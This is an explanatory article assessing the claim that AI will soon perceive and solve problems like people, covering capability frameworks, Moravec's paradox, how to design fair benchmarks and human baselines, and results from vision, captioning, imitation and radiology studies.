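# Perception, problem solving and other human cognitive tasks that AI systems can be expected to perform soon

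## The claim, its terms and its history

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that take thought when people do them. Its best-known products today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer code. Their fluency has led people to claim, roughly, that because AI has mastered language, it will soon perceive the world and solve complex problems as people do.

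That sentence makes two forecasts, one about perception and one about problem solving, and the word "so" marks success with language as evidence for both. "Soon" can't be checked without a date, so here it means by the end of 2028, unless a source sets another date. It also makes sense to take tasks one at a time, because the International AI Safety Report (2026) describes current abilities as "jagged", with the same systems excelling on difficult tests and failing at some basic tasks.

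### Cognitive tasks, perception and problem solving

A cognitive task is one that a person does mainly by taking in, storing or working on information. Recognising a neighbour's face and planning a route across town are cognitive tasks. Carrying a sofa upstairs is mostly physical, though working out how to turn it on the landing is cognitive.

Perception means getting usable information about the world from images, sound or other sensor signals. A person in the next room who hears that the kettle has boiled is perceiving. Problem solving means finding a way from a given state to a goal when no known routine leads there, such as getting home after the railway has cancelled the last train. Taking the usual train home is not problem solving, because the commuter already knows a routine that reaches the goal.

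Problems differ greatly in how much of the work someone has done before the solver starts. In a "mate in three" chess puzzle, White must force checkmate within three moves. The problem is well-defined because the solver knows the starting position, the legal moves and exactly what counts as success. It is also small enough for a computer to try every possible sequence of moves. A solution spans at most five turns, three by White and two by Black, and with about 30 legal moves at each turn there are 30⁵, or roughly 24 million, sequences.

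Rescuing a failing firm is an ill-defined problem. The new manager has no list of permitted moves. The owners, the staff and the bank may disagree about what counts as a rescue, such as whether selling the profitable half would qualify, and it can take years to find out whether a plan worked. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that the boundary between well-defined and ill-defined problems is blurry. An architect, for example, starts with a vague brief for a house and turns it, piece by piece, into smaller problems that have definite answers, and much of the skill lies in doing this.

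Perception and problem solving also overlap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides problem solving into understanding and representing the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge, setting sub-goals, planning a sequence of actions and carrying it out. Perception contributes to the first step. A system that misreads a diagram will get the geometry question wrong even if its geometry is perfect, and one cannot tell from the score alone which of the two failed.

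A language model in the strict sense takes in text and produces text. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images, and often video or sound. For example, a gardener can photograph a spotted tomato leaf, ask what is wrong with it and get an answer in words. Products usually run the model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. If a photograph shows a long, crumpled receipt, the harness may let the model enlarge one part at a time and add up the prices with a calculator.

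It is debatable whether the model or the whole system should get credit for the right total. Burnell and colleagues prefer to judge the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system has web search, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. They argue that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

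### Three ways to divide up cognition

In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. The indicators divide human ability into nine domains, each with a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers what AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. Vision and problem solving each have their own scale, but hearing does not, and speech comes under language. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of the abilities described there.

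The problem-solving scale runs roughly from well-defined to ill-defined problems. At level 1, someone has already stated the problem in precise terms such as equations or logical constraints. At level 3, the problem is in everyday language, like a word problem in an exam. At level 5, the system must identify an unstructured, socially complicated problem and draw on several fields to solve it. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote this part of the OECD indicators, think the hardest remaining challenges are spotting problems in everyday situations and putting them into a workable form. They add that tests of problem solving, for both people and AI, often leave these steps out. If they are right, a high score on such a test is mostly evidence of the ability to solve well-defined problems.

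Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, including perception, attention, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite" faculties because they draw on several building blocks. Burnell and colleagues define the faculties by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. They would give each system a profile showing the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty, based on a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

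They do not rate any actual system, and the three profiles in the framework are hypothetical. They do not think existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are adequate for this, partly because many are public and models may have seen the answers in training. They think useful tests of perception and problem solving already exist, but that there are large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition alongside the framework to build the missing tests.

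*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived statistically from more than a century of mental testing. Each component is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Perception falls mainly under visual processing and auditory processing. Problem solving has no component of its own. The closest is on-the-spot reasoning, which covers novel problems that learned habits cannot solve, and some other problem solving falls under mathematics. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

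The two schemes that do rate AI give these marks:

| Ability | OECD, state of AI in November 2024 (level, 1 to 5) | Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 in October 2025 (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 10 (reading and writing) |
| Vision | 3 | 4 |
| Hearing | no separate scale | 6 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 7 (on-the-spot reasoning), 10 (mathematics) |
| Memory | 3 (with knowledge and learning) | 0 (storing new memories), 4 (retrieval) |

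Levels are not percentages, so a level of 3 out of 5 is not equivalent to a score of 6 out of 10. The order within each column is still informative, and it differs between the columns for the two abilities in the claim. The OECD's experts rate vision above problem solving, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rate GPT-5's reasoning much higher than its vision.

Timing explains some of this. In November 2024 the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, had only just appeared, and the OECD panel judged a preview of one, OpenAI's o1, still too brittle for level 3. Progress was quick afterwards. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* says that GPT-4 struggled with simple logic puzzles and that GPT-5 approaches human fluidity and precision, especially in text.

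The raters also assessed different systems. The OECD rates the best AI of any kind, including specialised systems. To rate vision, it sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring ones that worked fairly robustly; half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. In problem solving, level 2 is the rating for symbolic AI, programs that manipulate explicit logical rules and outperform people in narrow areas such as planning logistics. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives language models only level 1 because they are brittle and tend to make things up. Hendrycks and colleagues tested single general-purpose models, which are closer to what the claim is about, but their reasoning tasks are short puzzles with definite answers and give little evidence of how a model would handle a problem such as a failing firm.

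Researchers also disagree about what counts as visual perception. Hendrycks and colleagues include making images and short videos in visual processing, and GPT-5 earned two of its four points in that category by making images. The other two, out of a possible four, were for perception in the narrower sense, such as recognising objects and describing clips. It got none for visual reasoning or for scanning a complex image. Their scheme also counts mental rotation, which means deciding whether two drawings show the same shape from different angles, as visual processing. Burnell and colleagues put the same skill under working memory, within executive functions, while the OECD treats reasoning about objects in space as an open challenge in problem solving. Whether failure at mental rotation counts as a problem with perception or with thinking therefore depends on the classification used.

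Definitions of perception also differ on whether it includes understanding text. Burnell and colleagues count it because AI systems take text in directly, whereas people have to read it with their eyes or fingers. By that definition, language models already perceive something, but the usual claim is clearly about sights and sounds.

The schemes also differ in how they calculate a total. Adding up ten equal parts lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an extreme deficiency in one faculty usually impairs a person's overall cognition, and applies the same principle to machines. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores instead of adding them gives zero. The separate scores are more useful than any total for judging a claim about two particular abilities.

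Both sets of marks are also getting old. Neither covers a model released in 2026, so they are better read as a record of past AI capabilities than of current ones. The OECD planned to update its scales in early 2026, but its newest ratings appear to be those from November 2024. It has continued to use the indicators, most recently in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May 2026 working paper that compares AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed GPT-5's 57 as the latest score.

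### Earlier forecasts and Moravec's paradox

People have been making versions of this claim for almost as long as there have been computers. Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He and Allen Newell published the talk the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon had some grounds for confidence, because he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. By 1965 he expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

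IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, three decades after Simon's deadline. The 1985 deadline for machines to do all human work passed with no machine close to meeting it. Simon's reasoning was similar to the reasoning behind the present claim. A machine had done something that seemed to need high intelligence, so he expected the rest to follow fairly soon. His failure casts doubt on the step from one impressive ability to all the others, but it does not refute today's forecasts, since today's systems have very little in common with the Logic Theorist.

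Some early researchers were also optimistic about machine perception. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology circulated a memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, with a plan for the group's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. The program was to divide a picture into likely objects and background, starting with simple things such as balls and bricks on a plain surface, and eventually to name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. Papert promised only part of a system, though the project is often remembered as a plan to solve vision in one summer. Even so, computers could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

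By the 1980s several researchers had noticed from these disappointments that tasks easy for people were hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

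Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly have left fewer offspring. The brain therefore has a lot of highly refined machinery for these tasks, which lets people see a cup without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old on Moravec's estimate, and selection has had little time to improve it. It feels hard because people are not very good at it. An engineer who wants to copy a human skill must reproduce what evolution put into it, and on this account evolution put far more into looking at a kitchen than into proving a theorem.

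If this is right, AI systems should become capable of formal problem solving before perception, and the usual claim is wrong to treat the two as arriving together. GPT-5's scores, full marks in mathematics and four out of ten in visual processing, fit that order reasonably well. Language and face recognition fit it badly. Language is also young by evolutionary standards, yet machines handled it poorly for half a century. Face recognition is presumably much older, but the OECD lists it among the typical tasks of level 3 vision systems, a level that AI had already reached in 2024.

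## How to turn the claim into a test

Moravec's paradox suggests an order in which machine abilities might arrive, but it gives no dates or pass mark. Anyone testing a forecast about perception or problem solving therefore has to specify the task and its input, the people to compare with, the time, tools and cost allowed, the measure of success, the threshold for passing, and the date. If any of these is left open, the forecaster can usually interpret the forecast so that it came true.

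A supermarket might want software to count the tins left on its shelves. This task is a fair example of everyday perception, and it shows how much each choice in designing a test matters.

### The task and the people

The input determines which ability the test measures. If the software gets one phone photograph of the shelf, the task is mostly visual. If an employee types in how many tins stand in each row, the task is only arithmetic. If the front tins hide others, the software has to infer what it cannot see, as a person would. A narrow task like this is easy to mark, but success at it is weak evidence about perception in general. The usual remedy is to test many narrow tasks. Burnell and colleagues would also vary the format, because quirks in the structure of one test can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

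The task description should also state whether the AI works alone. Researchers conventionally call a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline (the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks). *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out how well a person and an AI do together. It cites earlier research in which making a system more accurate on its own could make the team worse, because people found it hard to predict when the system would be wrong. A solo test fits the usual claim, which is that AI will perform the task itself, but a supermarket whose clerks will check every count needs a test of the clerks and the AI together.

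The next step is to choose which people to compare the system with. The average adult is the natural comparison for things nearly everyone can do, such as seeing and hearing. In the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, a system above the median matches at least half the people, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost all of them. For specialised work such as reading X-rays, the average adult is too easy a target because most people can't do it at all. An ordinary working expert is a better comparison, because that is who an employer would otherwise pay to do the work.

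The best expert is the right comparison for claims that AI exceeds all human ability, or that it can do frontier research. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, shows what this comparison requires. It recruited 24 researchers with experience in the field of their task and paid each to read up on it for 4 to 16 hours. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same computing budget, deadline and AI coding tool as the AI systems. Only the best human attempt at each task counted.

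The drawback is that "best" depends on how many people tried. If each of two experts has an even chance of reaching some standard, the better of the two reaches it 75% of the time, so a model given one try is being compared with people who had two between them. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify, which is a related problem.

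### Time, tools and cost

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much viewing conditions alone change a human score. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two answer options, and collected 35,136 answers from 153 people, counting a follow-up with the original answer options. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, enough for the gist of a scene, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

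In the main online study, people were 67% accurate when they had only a glimpse and didn't know the question in advance, and 81% accurate when they knew the question and took their time. Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second. Seven models therefore went from above human accuracy to below it only because the people were tested under different conditions. Most of the models were small or old, so these counts don't show how the best systems of late 2026 would compare with people.

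Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as standard because models also get the question together with the image. Even this condition can be unfair to people. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 99%, but participants in this study reached only 61% when choosing between two options. They could not zoom in, and many of the details were probably too small to see on the screen.

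Test conditions can reasonably be either equal or natural. Under equal conditions, the person and the AI system get the same photograph, instructions, tools and time limit, which is best for comparing abilities. Under natural conditions, each works as they would in practice, which is better for predicting usefulness. A shop worker can walk up to the shelf and move the tins, so a fair test of whether the software is worth buying should allow that.

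Cost and speed belong in the description too. Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they work through a problem in text before answering, and more effort takes more time and money. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both book it correctly.

### The measure of success

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Suppose it has probability p of solving a given task, and that separate tries are independent. Researchers then use three measures, each averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark:

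- pass@1 = p, the share of tasks solved in a single try
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the share solved at least once in k tries
- pass^k = pᵏ, the share solved in every one of k tries

Nobody knows p, so testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate from those. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in customer service, introduced pass^k and gives these formulas, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n:

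- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model solves a task in five of six tries, its pass@4 on that task is 1, because any four of the six tries must include a success. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failed try.

Which measure is right depends mainly on who catches the mistakes. A programmer who can run automatic checks on every attempt needs only one that works, and pass@k fits that case. A customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt and will not check it against the company's rules, so the company should look at pass^k. Pass@1 is the natural figure for typical performance, but it hides something, as two imaginary models with the same pass@1 show:

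| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves every task nine times in ten | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

With the first model, a user can learn which tasks to avoid. The second fails anywhere, without warning, but trying again nearly always works.

Telling these apart takes repeated runs, which are expensive. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, ran 507 tasks 20 times each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, often from a single run. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, cautions that pass^k can be read as the chance of k new successes only if the tries are independent and the set-up stays fixed. Updating the model would change the set-up.

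### The threshold and the date

The human median is a sensible threshold if the question is whether AI can replace the people now doing a task. An absolute standard is better where people themselves are not good enough, or where the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm mistakes do. Tasks with partial credit also need a threshold for what counts as a pass, and this can change which model looks best. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranks agents by how many tasks they pass on all three tries, with the pass threshold set at 0.75 out of 1. Raising the threshold to 0.80 barely changes the ranking, which has a correlation of 0.93 with the original, but at 0.90 the correlation falls to 0.74.

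A forecast with a date needs a rule about which systems count, since developers keep some of their strongest models unreleased. For the supermarket, "AI will soon see as well as people" might become a forecast that can turn out false: by 31 December 2028, a system on public sale will count the tins correctly on all four tries in at least 95% of 500 new phone photographs, for no more than 10p a photograph. Its single-try score will also be above the median of 100 shop workers given one minute per photograph.

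### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) made most of these choices explicitly in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their Google benchmark has 544 prompts that they consider easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original "seed" prompt and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The models could not search the web or run code.

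Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try and scored 100% on family pass@4, the at-least-once measure. Faisal describes the stricter measure, family pass^4, as giving credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, with four tries at each of the four prompts. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

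A family counts as correct only if all 16 answers are right. If errors were independent, a model with 97% on a single try would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.8% on a single try, would do so 70% of the time. The real scores, such as 85.8%, are far higher, so the errors must cluster, with many families nearly free of them and a few that go wrong often. Comparing 85.8% with 0.97⁴, which is about 0.89, would wrongly suggest that the errors are more or less random, because 0.97⁴ is the chance of getting a single prompt right four times.

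In an extreme case, a model would always fail the same 16 prompts, about 3% of the total, each in a different family. It would lose 16 of the 136 families and score 88%. The leading models are probably between this extreme and pure chance, but much closer to this extreme.

The clusters are mostly visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and more reasoning effort helped far less with visual perception than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that mistakes about position, direction or paths made up 31% of wrong answers and miscounts 23%. Images accompany 58% of the prompts (316 of 544), so vision accounts for a larger share of the errors than of the prompts.

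### How tests mislead

Those scores cannot be read as failure rates in ordinary use, because the prompts were selected for making models fail. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate seed four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A seed that the models have a 99% chance of getting right on each try has an 18% chance of passing this filter. At 90%, the chance of passing rises to 88%, so the harder seed is about five times as likely to get in. The reviewers also required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model.

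The human filter did the opposite, keeping a seed in the final set only if at least three of four human raters got it right, according to Faisal. Both filters widen the gap between people and machines. They help the exam find weaknesses, which is its purpose, but make it a poor guide to how common those weaknesses are.

Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge, also excluded questions that leading models could answer. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports first scores of 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1, which it says were intentionally low, and a leading score of 38.3% by January 2026. Selecting questions this way probably exaggerates both the initial gap and the later rise, because a model that had been unlucky on some questions would do better on a second try without having improved. HumanSightBench, a newer test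 of vision, likewise removes items that models solve.

Words such as "filtered", "adversarial" or "calibration panel" in a paper's description of how the dataset was built are the usual sign that models were used to filter it. Another sign is that the models used for filtering do worse than others of similar strength. The best remedy is to report scores on the unfiltered pool as well.

Weak human baselines are easier to spot. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit. Small samples make averages less certain because people differ. If individual scores typically vary by about 10 points around the mean, the average of five people is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and the average of a hundred by about 2.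 *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has a checklist that also works for tests in other fields. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

The answer key may be doubtful. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collected new human answers for several common benchmarks and found that people often disagreed with the official answers. If the human score on a supposedly easy test is well below 100% and there is no discussion of why, that is a reason to doubt the answer key.

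Leaked test questions raise a model's score without raising its ability. A leak is more likely if the test set is public and older than the model, or if the model does much better on old questions than on new ones of the same kind. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private, but testing a company's model can still reveal the questions to the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to prevent this.

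Many papers use a language model to mark the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Scale Labs has OpenAI's o3-mini pick out each final answer and compare it with the correct one. This is fairly safe when the answer is a number or a name, but much riskier for essays or plans, where the model may give higher marks for length or a familiar style. A paper that relies on a model to mark answers should report how often it agrees with human markers on a sample of the same answers, and leaving that figure out is a bad sign.

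Guessing raises multiple-choice scores. If a person knows a share q of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, the expected score is q + (1 − q)/m, so 81% on two-option questions corresponds to knowing about 62%. When Kang and colleagues gave people the original options on a subset of their questions, up to five instead of two, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Guessing raises scores even more under pass@k. With four options, blind guessing gives a pass@4 of 68%. Readers should look for the number of options and the chance score, and be wary if the paper gives neither.

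Finally, the harness can matter more than the model. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unknown rules, with one harness and 99.9% with another. A table is suspect if it sets one company's own figures beside figures from independent testers and has no column for tools, reasoning effort or cost.

### A hard case for "human level"

A system could be more accurate than the average person but occasionally make a mistake that no sane adult would make. Humanity's First Exam is close to a real example, because its questions were chosen as ones it would be absurd for a model to fail. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8%. The comparison is rough because there were few raters, but it is fairer than comparing their single-attempt score with the models' 85.8%, which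 is for 16 right answers in a row.

Whether that amounts to human level depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a clerk miscounts 100 shelves in every 1,000 by a tin or two, and each slip costs the supermarket £1. The software makes 20 such slips, but on one other shelf it reports 4,000 tins where there are 40. The shop then orders nothing for a month and loses £500. The clerk's 100 errors cost £100 in total, while the software's 21 cost £520.

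Absurd mistakes can at least be easy to catch. A rule that rejects any count larger than the shelf can hold would prevent the £500 loss, and the software would then be clearly better. The rule would not help if the software had counted the tins in an advertisement behind the shelf and reported a plausible 55. It matters how often strange errors get past the checks in place, and an accuracy score does not measure this.

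A small test can also miss rare, absurd errors. If a system makes one in every 1,000 tries on average, a test of 544 questions has a 58% chance of containing none. It takes about 3,000 tries without such an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. People have lapses too, so a fair comparison needs a similar number of human answers. For the supermarket, these could come from 60 clerks with 50 photographs each.

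## Recognising and describing what is seen and heard

### From naming objects to describing scenes

Naming the main object in a photograph was one of the first everyday perceptual tasks at which researchers announced that machines had overtaken people. The evidence came from a yearly competition, held from 2010 to 2017, that used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. A program gave five guesses for each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, and it made an error if none was right. In 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections) had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for its nearest rival. By 2015 the winner's error rate was below 4%.

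The 5.1% human error rate in these comparisons came from one man. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised less, got 12% wrong. The image categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the test partly measured people's knowledge of dog breeds.

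Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a better comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people and found that only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. They also used a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected by the same procedure as the first. Every model lost accuracy on the second set, but the people did not. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, a review from the same year, limits the claim of human-level accuracy to ImageNet's own pictures.

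A label such as "boy" also leaves out most of what a person takes in at a glance. In one film still, a boy yelps as a chuckling nurse gives him a vaccine. A 2017 captioning model described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", and a 2024 model mentioned the injection and the boy's reaction. The example comes from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026), which compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 with people at describing a scene in one sentence.

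The study used 200 images. Half were drawn at random from MS-COCO, a standard dataset of mostly simple scenes, and half were film frames that research assistants chose because understanding them takes some reasoning about what people are doing to each other. Twenty online workers described each image, and 50 others voted for the best descriptions. The description with the most votes became the gold standard, the next four served as the top-ranked human descriptions, and the last four served as the bottom-ranked ones.

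Murlidaran and Eckstein scored each description by converting it and the gold standard into two lists of 3,072 numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the cosine of the angle between the lists. Sentences that mean the same thing score close to 1, even if they share few words.

On the film frames, the four models that predate multimodal chatbots scored well below the bottom-ranked people. The five later models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored close to the top-ranked people and did about as well on film frames as on simple scenes. The films might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 pictures of their own that had never been online. The results were similar.

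They also sorted the mistakes into five types. For the recent models, this meant asking follow-up questions, such as what a certain person was holding, to find out whether the model had missed an object or just not mentioned it.

| Type of error | Meaning | Average similarity to the gold standard, all nine models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 |
| Scene understanding | recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | 0.467 |
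| Recognition | gives an object the wrong name | 0.411 |
| Detection | misses a relevant object | 0.405 |
| Hallucination | mentions an object that isn't there | 0.381 |
| Spatial dependence | relies on different parts of the image from people | 0.560 |

Recent models rarely made the first four kinds of error, but they still made errors of spatial dependence. To measure these, the researchers covered a third of the image at a time and checked how much the description changed from the original. In a picture of townspeople fleeing a fire, people described a woman in a busy street when the flames were covered, so their descriptions depended heavily on the flames. The researchers counted an error if covering a different third changed the model's description most, and the mismatch was much larger than the usual one between two people.

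This measure is rather noisy because it correlates only three numbers per image. Two unrelated sets of three normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9 about 29% of the time. It is also debatable whether a model that describes the scene correctly from different evidence has made a mistake.

A more serious problem is that the researchers checked the similarity score against human raters only on descriptions from three of the old models, which are often badly wrong. The score agreed well with the raters, but that is little evidence that it can distinguish a good description from an excellent one, so the recent models may be less close to the best people than they appear. The finding that the recent models beat the weakest human descriptions is much safer. Murlidaran and Eckstein also warn against extending their result to all perceptual tasks, since other researchers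 have found that such models do poorly on counting and spatial relations.

### Being accurate and passing for human

A system can be as accurate as people without giving the answers that people give. A system that always stated the exact number of sweets in a jar would be perfectly accurate, but nobody would mistake it for a person. To pass for human, it would have to guess and be wrong by about as much as people are.

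*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, measured this second ability. The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on three language tasks and three vision tasks. In 72,191 trials, judges then decided whether an answer came from a person or a machine. These "Turing-like tests" are named after Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation.

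The study's summary measure, imitation detectability, is the average of the share of human answers that judges correctly attributed to people and the share of AI answers that they correctly attributed to machines. Judges who can't tell the difference score 0.5 and perfect judges score 1. The table's detectability figures for the vision tasks are calculated from these two shares.

| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Detectability |
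|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Holding a conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Naming the dominant colour of an image | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

All six figures are close to chance, which could be because the machines imitate people well or because the judges have little idea what to look for. Judges' lack of knowledge partly explains the eye-movement results, since they were right only half the time even when the researchers laid eye movements recorded for one picture over a different picture. The three-word task is more informative, because most people know what someone would naturally mention in a photograph. The best imitator on that task, a program called Detectron, fooled judges 49% of the time and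 tended to pick the same conspicuous objects as people. Google's commercial image service fooled them 35% of the time.

Captioning models that score higher on accuracy are not always better at passing for human. The model GIT beat another, BLIP, on the usual captioning scores, which measure overlap with reference captions, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for human ones. In a test of conversation, judges even labelled exchanges between two copies of an old chatbot, Blenderbot, as human more often (67% of the time) than real conversations between people (64%).

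Human judges also missed information in the captions. A simple statistical classifier given the text of a caption but not the image correctly labelled 72% of human captions and 83% of AI ones. However, it had been trained on many more examples than the judges had received. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the same number, the judges did better.

Many of the models in the study are old, because its first version dates from 2022. In its live conversation test, judges identified the chatbot, GPT-3.5, every time. Newer systems are better at passing as human. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which models told to adopt a particular personality fooled judges more than half the time. Neither result is evidence of how well a model sees or hears, so the accuracy figures are more useful to someone who needs an image described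 correctly.

### Medical and scientific images

AI systems that read medical scans and laboratory images should be compared with working experts. Some of the best studies are in radiology, where later tests can often establish which patients had cancer.

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI system with 62 radiologists on 400 scans. The AI system had an AUROC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without it. Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for pancreatic cancer on CT scans in the PANORAMA study, with 0.92 for the AI system and 0.88 for 68 radiologists.

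Radiologists in such experiments have less information than usual, so Saha and colleagues also compared the AI with the original readings made in hospital practice, when doctors knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. In this comparison, the AI's advantage disappeared. When both detected cancers at the same rate, they were almost equally good at clearing healthy patients, and the study could not confirm that the AI was no worse.

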